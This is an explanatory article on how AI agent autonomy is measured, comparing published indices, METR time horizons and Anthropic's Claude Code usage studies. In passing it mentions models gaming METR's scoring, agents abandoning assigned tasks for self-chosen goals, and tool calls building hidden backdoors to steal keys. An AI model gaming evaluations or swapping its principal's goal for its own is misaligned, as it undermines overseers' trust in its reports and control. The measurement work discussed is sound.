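# Measuring How Autonomous an AI System Is: Dimensions, Scores and Composite Indices

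## What an autonomy index is and which dimensions the published ones use

An autonomy index is a number that expresses how far an AI agent acts on its own. Researchers score the agent on several aspects of its behaviour, such as how long it works before a person steps in or how much it remembers from one week to the next, and then combine the scores. Several of these indices appeared in 2025 and 2026, while companies were releasing AI systems that write software, browse the web and operate a computer with little supervision.

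Autonomy indices are meant to inform decisions. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, use one to set how closely an organisation monitors each of its agents. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators use measurements of this kind to set limits and that insurers use them to set premiums. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model inside most current agents.) These uses only make sense if the number tracks autonomy, and it is easy to measure a closely related property by mistake.

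### Agent, autonomy, capability

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) notes that even Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for such systems acknowledges the lack of consensus. Companies also define the term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses a language model directing its own process and tool use. A fixed script that uses a language model at one step could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

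For measurement, it works best to define an agent broadly, as an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The software, called the harness, runs the model in a loop, stores its memory and connects its tools.

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without people directing, approving or triggering what it does. These three kinds of involvement can vary separately. For example, a user might leave the whole plan to the agent but approve every step, or approve nothing in advance but start each run by hand. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) is the strictest about triggers. Its top ratings for behavior during idle periods are reserved for systems that stay active after all prompts, schedules and outside events are removed.

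An agent's measured autonomy also depends on whether other AIs can count as its users or only humans can. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by the absence of the user, who may be an AI. An agent that takes orders from another agent all day has little autonomy under that definition, but may have a great deal if only humans count.

Capability is what a system can accomplish, whether or not anyone lets it. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a strong agent that must consult its user before each action has less autonomy than a weak one that runs unattended on a simple chore. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) supports this by placing a standard robot vacuum cleaner at the same intermediate level of autonomy as an assistant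 that uses a large language model to book travel and make calls.

Presgraves rates ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Pro, at 1.57 out of 5 for autonomy while a user is engaged with it, slightly below Apple's Siri at 1.71. The ratings are one person's provisional judgments from documentation, so the small gap proves little, but a capability scale would be very unlikely to rank Siri higher.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the capability side of this distinction. It reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish at a given success rate. Presgraves reads this as a measure of how much a system gets done once someone has told it to act alone, not of whether it acts without being told. That is right by definition, but the two are surely correlated in practice, since few people leave a weak agent alone for long.

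### The thing scored is a deployed system

An autonomy score cannot belong to a model alone, because the same model can run under different permission settings. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is an example. In its Manual mode, according to Anthropic, a person reviews every action. The acceptEdits setting allows file operations without a prompt. In bypassPermissions mode, Anthropic says, the software approves every call that reaches that step of its checks, except for a few actions that no mode approves automatically.

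Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but don't change what the software allows. The same model would therefore get very different scores depending on the permission mode, on any measure that counts actions between approvals, so any such score for Claude needs to specify the mode.

Tools and environment matter as much as permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, say that the profile of the same underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools developers attach to it. They grade an agent's power to affect its environment, which they call efficacy, from E.0 to E.5. An agent with a narrow set of actions gets E.1 in a simulation and E.3 if it can move physical objects.

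Boddy and Joseph instead propose training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations to measure the agent's agency, and shifting those activations to raise or lower it. Their paper reports no experiments. Even if the method works, a probe measures a disposition of the model, which a permission rule in the harness would not change unless it also changed the model's input. A model strongly disposed to act independently would therefore score high on the probe even in Manual mode, with a person approving each of its steps.

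### Risk and agency

Risk depends on what an agent could damage, how likely the damage is and whether anyone can reverse it. Autonomy affects risk, but so do the stakes, which lie outside the agent. Wang and colleagues call their index the Agency-Risk Index and describe its output as a risk assessment, but its twelve criteria all concern the agent itself: how it plans, learns and remembers, and how much it may decide. Financial exposure and ease of recovery appear in a separate example table for organisations writing their own containment rules. The index would put an agent that tidies a test database in the same tier as one that trades shares if both had the same design and authority to decide.

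Philosophers commonly use "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three families of view: that agency requires acting on beliefs and desires, that it can arise without prior intention, and that its fuller forms require reflection on one's own desires. None of the published indices measures agency in any of these senses. Bent therefore writes "agenticness" instead, while Presgraves keeps "agency" but specifies that the scores describe behaviour, not inner experience.

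Feng and colleagues define agency more narrowly and treat it as separate from autonomy. In their sense, an agent that can call only a calculator has little agency because it can carry out few intentions, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but asks for feedback at every turn has high agency and low autonomy.

### The parts of an index

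An index has six parts, and each depends on the one before it: a concept, dimensions, indicators, a common scale, weights and a combining rule. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes a good specimen because the paper spells out all six. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they can use; the paper borrows the idea of a ladder.)

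The concept being measured is progress from fixed automation to general machine intelligence. It has ten dimensions, called "axes", each scored separately. Each axis needs an indicator, which is an observable quantity. The indicator for the Autonomy axis is the average number of actions the agent takes per task without interruption, with each task's count capped at a horizon H so that one very long run cannot inflate the result.

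A count of actions and a rate of forgetting must then be put on a common scale before they can be combined. For each axis, Chojecki fixes two anchors, the raw values that become 0 and 1, and scales the values between them proportionally. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that H is 50 and an agent manages 10, 25 and 80 uninterrupted actions on three tasks. Divided by H and capped at 1, these counts become 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.57. With anchors at 0.2 and 0.9, the agent scores 0.52. Lowering the upper anchor to 0.6 raises the score to 0.92 for the same log. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the anchors or the agent changed.

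Most axes then get a weight of 1, while self-revision gets 1.5 and physical embodiment gets 0.5. The combining rule, here a weighted geometric mean, turns the ten scores into a composite index, a single number for the whole agent.

Some researchers report the dimension scores side by side, as a profile, instead of combining them into one number. Presgraves computes one average for engaged periods and another for idle periods, does not combine them, and considers the profile more meaningful than either. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses the name AAI Index for a list of separate scores, though Chojecki's composite has the same name. An agent reaches a level only if every score on the list clears that level's threshold.

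Two invented agents with invented scores can illustrate the effect of these choices. Agent A is a coding agent that writes freely in a software repository and forgets almost everything between sessions. Agent B is a monitoring agent that runs for weeks but is allowed to change very little. Which one is more autonomous depends on the dimension being measured, so the two are hard to rank on a single ladder of levels, the older way of grading machines.

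### From ladders to dimensions

Scales of autonomy began with work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a human doing the whole job to a computer deciding and acting without regard to the human. At levels in between, the computer suggests options, acts once a person agrees, or acts first and reports afterwards. The levels are ordered by who decides, and nearly every later scale of autonomy has kept some version of this ordering.

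The format is familiar from cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers' standard, SAE J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 3, the vehicle handles all aspects of driving under certain conditions, while the driver stays ready to take over. At Level 4, no driver needs to intervene when specific conditions are met. A level therefore depends partly on where the car is driving, which makes the standard an early example of scoring a deployment rather than a machine.

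Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents in general. Their scale starts at A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At A.2, the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3, the agent does most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it needs nobody as long as circumstances stay within bounds. At A.5, the highest level, it performs all tasks without oversight, which they consider undesirable unless the system's power to affect the world is fully contained.

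Feng and colleagues instead define levels of autonomy by the user's role, which is operator at Level 1, collaborator at Level 2, consultant at Level 3, approver at Level 4 and observer at Level 5. In a thought experiment, they vary only this role and keep the agent's model, tools, computer and task the same. The task is to study the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, they divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. At Level 3, the agent plans and executes by itself and asks the user about preferences. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but cannot take over its work. The thought experiment makes a clear case for their view that autonomy is a design decision, but it doesn't explain how an outsider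 who sees only logs would tell a Level 2 agent from a Level 3 one.

The same level number can mean different things on these scales, so "Level 3 autonomy" is hard to interpret without the name of the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems with at least intermediate autonomy, and equates A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It applies its own test, which requires a system to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

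Agent B shows the other weakness. It works for weeks without anyone's approval, so a ladder built on the user's role puts it near the top, although it can barely affect the systems it watches. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address such cases by grading efficacy, goal complexity and generality alongside autonomy, and drawing up a profile for each system.

### What five schemes score

The table groups the dimensions of five published schemes by subject. Some placements are judgment calls, especially the first entry in the Presgraves column, Cognitive Autonomy, which covers thinking without a prompt more than acting without approval. A dash means that the scheme has no separate dimension for that subject, though another of its dimensions may include it.

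| What the dimension is about | Presgraves: Autonomous Agency Scale | Chojecki: AAI-Index | Wang and colleagues: Agency-Risk Index | Boddy and Joseph: agency | Bent: agenticness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without people | Cognitive autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Independent operation | Autonomy |
| Goals and planning | Goal formation | Planning depth | – | Goal persistence | Goal-directed behaviour |
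| Memory and continuity | Temporal persistence | Memory/persistence | Continuity | – | Temporal coherence |
| Environment and tools | Environmental agency | Tool economy; embodiment | – | – | Environmental interaction |
| Learning and self-change | – | Self-revision | Adaptability | – | Learning and adaptation |
| Dealings with others | Social agency | Sociality/coordination | – | – | – |
| Found in one scheme only | Creative agency; self-awareness | Generality; world-model fidelity; economic throughput | – | Preference rigidity | – |

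Acting without people is the only row with an entry for every scheme. Four schemes have a dimension for goals and planning, and Wang and colleagues include them under Autonomy. Memory or continuity also appears in four schemes. Three schemes score the environment, three score learning, and only two cover dealings with others.

The dimensions that appear only once partly reflect their makers' purposes. Presgraves's scale includes creative agency, possibly because Presgraves developed it alongside the systems it first scored, including the author's own companion program, which publishes creative work without being asked. Preference rigidity, the tendency to keep the same preferences across tasks whatever the task calls for, fits Boddy and Joseph's concern about loss of control.

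Three of Chojecki's dimensions measure performance: breadth across task families, accuracy of stated probabilities, and tasks done per dollar. The paper accordingly calls its composite "composite capability", and the Autonomy axis carries a tenth of the total weight under the default settings. An office script that repeats fixed steps must score at least 0.95 on that axis to qualify for the bottom level, AAI-0, while the level for full general intelligence requires 0.90. The higher threshold makes sense because nobody interrupts a script. But it means that AAI-0 systems run with hardly any human involvement, whereas in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* the same label refers to systems that need human oversight at every step.

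The meaning of "autonomy" varies most. Chojecki defines it as a capped count of uninterrupted actions. Bent includes how well a system recovers from errors, which is partly a capability. In *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026), another Autonomy Index is the degree to which decision authority has passed from people to AI within an infrastructure. Wang and colleagues score their Autonomy dimension from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: planning, goal management, the handling of tools and resources, and decision authority, which is the only one that directly concerns people.

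Two scores that are both labelled Autonomy can differ widely for the same agent. An agent might replan as it goes, set its own sub-goals and delegate to helper agents, but need a person's approval for every action. It can get full marks on three of the four criteria and zero on decision authority, which makes 9 points out of 12, or 0.75. On Chojecki's count, it never takes more than one action without interruption, so with a horizon of 50 it scores 0.02 before rescaling.

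Other terms also change meaning from paper to paper. Boddy and Joseph use "persistence" to mean that an agent keeps pursuing its goal when its first attempts fail. Chojecki uses it to mean that the agent still retrieves facts days later, and Presgraves uses it to cover identity as well as memory. Definitions can change even within one research group. Bent introduced temporal coherence as consistent operation over time through memory and awareness of state, but a year later Lassiter and Bent described it as logical consistency across memory, context and intent.

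Dimensions about goals can reward opposite behavior. Presgraves gives high marks for goal formation to a system that invents and pursues its own objectives. An agent that dropped its assigned task for an objective it judged better would score well on goal formation but poorly on Boddy and Joseph's goal persistence.

Some schemes also set conditions that a system must meet before it is scored. Bent requires a system to change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals over several steps, and retain a representation of its situation between interactions. A strict reader could exclude both Agent A, which forgets almost everything between sessions, and Agent B, which changes almost nothing, even though most people in the field would readily call them agents.

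The four rows of the table with the most entries correspond to four dimensions that can be defined without the disputed words. Human independence is how little an agent relies on people's approval, correction or prompting. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal over time, despite obstacles and distractions. This is narrower than the table's row on goals and planning, because a long plan is mostly evidence of capability. Cross-session memory is information that survives the end of a session and affects later behaviour. Environmental coupling is how strongly the agent and the systems outside it affect each other.

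Learning could reasonably count as a fifth dimension, since it has as many entries as the environment. But if an agent's model stays fixed after release, most of what it learns has to be stored in notes or changed files, which measures of memory will largely capture.

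## Human independence: how long and how often an agent acts without people

Human independence is harder to score than it looks, even though logs record approvals, corrections and prompts, because researchers measure three different quantities under this heading: how hard a task an agent could finish without help, how much people let it do before they step in, and whether it begins anything without a prompt. A strong coding agent may be able to finish hard tasks alone even if its owner approves every edit. A nightly backup script runs with almost no intervention, but it can only do a simple task and never initiates anything itself.

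### What an agent could do unaided

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely cited measures of unaided ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time.

To get there, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who finished it. (For some tasks METR has no reliable times and falls back on expert estimates.) It then puts the model in a harness, runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and checks for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. Finally it fits a curve of this form to the results:

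P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

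Later models have much longer horizons. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, it added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR extended the tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and some are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical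 arguments less well than people did. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark may therefore be a poor guide to how far an agent gets alone when a person has to judge the result.

The individual horizons are also much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time, about four months in the original chart, changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow as a group, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anything from about two hours to more than eleven.

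An index that put time horizons on an ordinary logarithmic scale would also score some gains equally when one is much harder to achieve than the other. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

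METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most work, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people score the results as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds far shorter horizons than on benchmarks. At 80% success, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam is arguing against fast forecasts, but his data come from real work, so they count for more here than another benchmark would.

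Even a perfectly measured horizon would not be a score for human independence. METR says the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also does not count a batch of small jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Agent B, the invented monitoring agent, may run for three weeks without human intervention, but if each of its checks would take an engineer two minutes, it has shown only that it can do two-minute tasks.

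### What people let agents do

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which came out in February, researchers looked at latitude in actual use. They had two sources of data. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions from start to finish. On the public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products, they could see thousands of different deployments but only one tool call at a time. (A tool call is a single request by the model to do something, such as run code or send a message.)

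The main measure for Claude Code is turn length, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before the study. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work may explain the decline.

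The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, because if they were, each release should have produced a jump. It also reports that between August and December, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes from these two findings that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

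Anthropic compares METR's five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own 99.9th-percentile turn length, about 42 minutes by then, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because METR's figure is the time a human expert would need. An agent seven times faster than the expert would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so at that speed the longest turns in Claude Code would already be close to METR's ceiling. Anthropic's internal figures are better evidence for an overhang, though they come from one company's staff using their own product, and Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

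Anthropic then compared users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval (no manual approval of any action) in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

These figures compare newer users with more experienced ones, not one month with the next. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may also just reflect users changing that setting.

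Experienced users give the agent more independence when measured by approvals, but less when measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation, which seems right, is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions, in which case interruptions per turn could rise while interruptions per action stay flat. Anyone building an index therefore has to specify whether the score counts approvals, corrections or both, and whether it counts them per turn or per action.

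Claude also stops on its own. Compared with the simplest tasks, it asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex ones, where it asks more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It also stops to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and for approval (11%). People most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

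An index that rewards long uninterrupted runs would lower an agent's score each time the agent asked a person a question. That is correct by definition, because the agent did rely on a person. But a developer could then raise the score by training the model to guess instead of asking.

### Scoring single actions

Anthropic could not measure turns on the public API, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude rate each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. For risk, 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings within each group.

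The groups with the highest autonomy were mostly low in risk. Routine checks of a system's health and status scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and automatic cryptocurrency trades scored 7.7 and 2.2. Moving sodium metal and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored higher for risk, at 4.8, but only 2.9 for autonomy. A few groups were high on both, including building hidden backdoors to steal access keys (autonomy 8.0, risk 6.0). However, Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests rather than real attacks.

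Agent B would fit among the system health checks. It would score about 8, higher than nearly everything else in the sample, although little can go wrong in its work.

Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each point on the scale and relied on the model's general judgment, so it treats the ratings as comparative. A group rated 8 probably acts more independently than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as independently, and there is no sound basis for averaging these ratings with scores from another scale.

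From the same data, Anthropic estimates that 73% of calls came from agents with a person in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the hardest. Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because it found in manual checks that Claude had sometimes identified a person where there was none.

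Estimates of independence can also be too high, because a human may review the work of an agent that seems to act alone later, in the customer's own software, where Anthropic cannot see. The sample also consists of calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a hundred files counts a hundred times. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls, so the averages describe coding agents better than any other kind.

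### Why the length of a turn is a poor measure

A turn can get longer or shorter without any change in how much people leave to the agent. The simplest cause is speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times faster. If the model spends the whole turn writing, this mode shortens a 50-minute turn to 20 minutes, though the agent does the same work and the user steps in just as rarely. Subagents, helper agents that work on parts of a task at the same time, also shorten turns, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them.

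Turn length also includes time spent waiting, such as when a slow test suite runs on the user's machine or the agent hangs. In 17% of interruptions, people stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or excessive, so some long turns are stalled ones that nobody had yet noticed. Anthropic acknowledges most of these problems and calls turn length an imperfect proxy. It says it measures the net result of all these influences and cannot separate them.

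A new model could therefore lower its agent's score in an index just by being faster. Two companies also could not compare their agents by turn length unless the agents ran at similar speeds on similar jobs.

The number of actions an agent takes, unlike the time it runs, does not depend on how fast it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) reports such counts for about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

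The June study also measured who made the decisions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution and about 16 when it controlled the planning.

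Measuring who makes the decisions comes closer to capturing human independence than any measure of time, because it separates an agent that carries out someone else's plan from one that makes its own. An agent could take 60 actions in a row after a person had already made every important decision. The drawback is that a model has to read each transcript and judge what counts as a decision, whereas a program can count actions.

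The number of actions also depends on the user. Each prompt led to about five actions in sessions where Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and 12 where it rated them an expert. The gap appeared within every kind of work. The same agent would score more than twice as high with experts as with novices, so anyone publishing a score would need to specify who was using the agent.

Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover interactive sessions. The June study excludes non-interactive use, in which the agent runs inside an automated process with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. The omission matters for measuring independence because the excluded sessions have the least human involvement.

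### Counting uninterrupted actions

The Autonomy axis of Chojecki's AAI-Index rests on a capped count of actions. With a for the number of uninterrupted actions on a task and H for the cap, the raw score is the average, over all tasks, of

min(a/H, 1)

Chojecki sets no standard value for H and advises choosing one for each field, because a long software build takes more steps than filling in a web form. The examples below use an H of 50.

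The two invented agents get their first scores from invented logs of five tasks each. Agent A, the coding agent, takes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 uninterrupted actions. Dividing by 50 and capping at 1 gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.6. Agent B, the monitoring agent, takes 35, 45, 45, 50 and 60, which become 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 and average 0.9. Because the anchors are 0 and 1, these raw scores are also the final scores.

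The cap matters more than it might seem to. With the same logs, the scores change as follows.

| Cap H | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Agent B stays ahead in each case, but its lead is 0.10, 0.30 or 0.11 depending on the cap. The cap can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose Agent A's longest run had lasted 800 actions instead of 80. With a cap of 50, it would still score 0.6 and trail Agent B. With a cap of 1,000, it would score 0.18 and move ahead of Agent B, which would score only about 0.05.

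Chojecki's cap discounts very long runs, whereas Anthropic considers the longest turns the most revealing because they show where autonomy is heading. The cap is useful for measuring how an agent usually behaves, but anyone worried about what it might do over a weekend has reason to focus almost entirely on the longest runs. Chojecki also asks evaluators to publish the full distribution of a and the share of tasks finished without human intervention, which would let readers assess both.

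If each prompt starts about 10 actions, as the June data suggest, and that figure is a mean, a real agent's raw score with a cap of 50 is at most 0.2. It is probably lower, because the cap counts the rare runs of more than 100 actions as only 50. Both invented agents are therefore far more independent than a typical interactive session with Claude Code, if each turn counts as a task.

The definition is ambiguous when a task takes several turns. Suppose an agent takes 10 actions, a person corrects it, it takes 40 more, the person corrects it again, and it finishes after another 10. The number of uninterrupted actions could be 40 (the longest run), 20 (the average run) or 10 (the run before the first correction). With a cap of 50, the score for this task would be 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2.

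It is also unclear what counts as one action. An agent that writes a script with a hundred steps and runs it may have taken two actions, while an agent that carries out the same steps one by one has taken a hundred. METR observes that agents often need fewer actions than people because they can write working code in one go. As models improve, the count may therefore fall even if the task and the level of supervision stay the same. Counting actions removes the effect of an agent's speed, but the result still depends on how efficiently it works.

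The index also needs a rule for whether approvals count as interruptions. If they do, an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode scores only 0.02. If only corrections count, the same agent could score 1 on a day when its user approved everything. A person who quietly fixes the agent's work also makes the agent look more independent than it is. Chojecki lists this hidden help among the threats to the index and proposes mandatory logs and random audits.

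The formula doesn't measure the quality of the work, so an agent that takes 60 useless steps without interruption gets the maximum score. Chojecki measures quality separately, with the delegability frontier. An evaluator sets a maximum number of human interventions per task, say 10, and then gradually lowers it. At an autonomy demand of 0.7, the agent may use 3 interventions on average, and at a demand of 1 it may use none. The evaluator records the best average quality the agent can reach at each level.

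The result is a curve of quality against independence. If quality stays above the required standard up to a demand of 0.7 and then drops below it, 70% of the range is delegable. This is a better guide to how much supervision an agent needs than a count of actions, because it shows how much supervision improves quality. It also takes far more work to produce, since someone has to run the same tasks at many levels of help. Chojecki's paper describes the method but doesn't test it on any real agent.

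### Whether the agent starts anything itself

Approvals and corrections both come after a task has begun. The count of actions does not include whether a person was needed to start the task, so an agent that runs for an hour after each prompt and then sits idle until the next one can score 1.

The Idle-Gap Test in the Autonomous Agency Scale is meant to isolate initiative. Presgraves distinguishes an idle period, when no user is engaged and no task is running, from the stricter idle gap, when there is also no scheduled trigger and no outside event. An evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and event and observes whether the agent still does anything that comes from its own internal state. If it does nothing, its idle behaviour can rate no higher than Level 3 out of 5, however well it performs tasks.

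The levels below Level 4 depend on what triggered the activity. A system that only stores or queues material for the user to pick up is Level 1. One that runs an overnight batch job is Level 2, because a clock started it. A system that responds to an outside event and adapts its response to the context is Level 3. Only activity that continues when all triggers are removed can reach Level 4.

No software could pass this test if it were applied literally. A program runs when a processor executes it, and a language model produces nothing until its harness calls it. Even an agent that seems to think continuously is usually a loop that calls the model repeatedly, often on a timer. Removing the timer would stop any such agent, so the test would not measure how independently it acts from people.

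Presgraves therefore distinguishes two roles a clock can play. It is a "rule" if one can predict the output from the trigger, as with an instruction to post a quote every hour. It is a "substrate" if the tick only allocates computing time, and what the agent does comes from its internal state and can't be predicted from the triggering rule alone. An agent woken regularly by a timer can still pass if it acts on whatever its internal state then produces. In a system that mixes the two, only the part driven by internal state earns credit for Level 4.

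There is a good argument for some such line. A person who gets up by an alarm clock still decides what to do that day. Similarly, if the purpose is to find out where an agent's choice of activity comes from, it doesn't matter whether the agent wakes on a regular schedule.

The problem is that unpredictable content is easy to produce. An ordinary scheduled job might run every hour and tell a language model to read its notes, write down any thought that occurs to it and save the result. Nobody could predict the output from the schedule, and the output depends on notes the agent wrote itself. By Presgraves's definition this looks like a substrate, and the agent might reach Level 4. If the instruction were changed to "summarise the error log", the agent would drop back to Level 2, even with the same timer, model and memory. In both cases a person decided that the agent would run every hour and,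 in general terms, what it would do.

Presgraves acknowledges that the ratings depend on this distinction and that a rater who rejects it would cap the affected scores at Level 2. The distinction matters in practice because the only one of six rated systems to pass is a companion program that Presgraves developed.

An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. An evaluator could save the agent's internal state, let the timer fire many times from it, and repeat this with several other states. If the activity differed between states by more than the model's ordinary randomness would explain, the state would be shaping what the agent does. That would rule out the simplest cases, such as a script that picks a random quote. It would not settle whether an hourly instruction to have a thought counts as a trigger, because that depends on what "initiative" means.

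The length of observation also affects the result. An agent that acts on its own about once a week will look dormant to someone who watches for a day.

Neither invented agent is close to the disputed line. Agent A does nothing between prompts. Agent B runs on a timer, reads its measurements and sends an alert if one crosses a threshold, so it would do nothing without the timer and the outside systems. Its score of 0.9 for human independence reflects how rarely people stop it once it is running, so it would keep that score even if a person had to start every run by hand.

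## Goal persistence: whether an agent keeps pursuing the same goal

An agent can run for hours without human intervention and still drop the task its user gave it. A coding agent told to fix a login bug might start tidying unrelated files, and its log would show as long a run of uninterrupted actions as if it had kept working on the bug. A score for independence from humans doesn't measure whether the agent kept its goal, which is one reason most schemes also have a dimension for goals.

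### Four things persistence can mean

"Persistence" covers several behaviours that need different tests. An agent may try again after a failure, for example when its first fix breaks the login page. It may resist distractions, such as an odd warning in another part of the code. It may keep its goal unchanged over a long run, so that "fix the bug without touching the database" does not become "fix the bug" three hundred steps later. Some scales also give an agent credit for setting its own goals, such as redesigning the login page.

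Goal persistence should be scored separately from whether an agent sets its own goals. Self-set goals can conflict with the assigned one, and an agent that never sets its own goals can still pursue an assigned goal perfectly.

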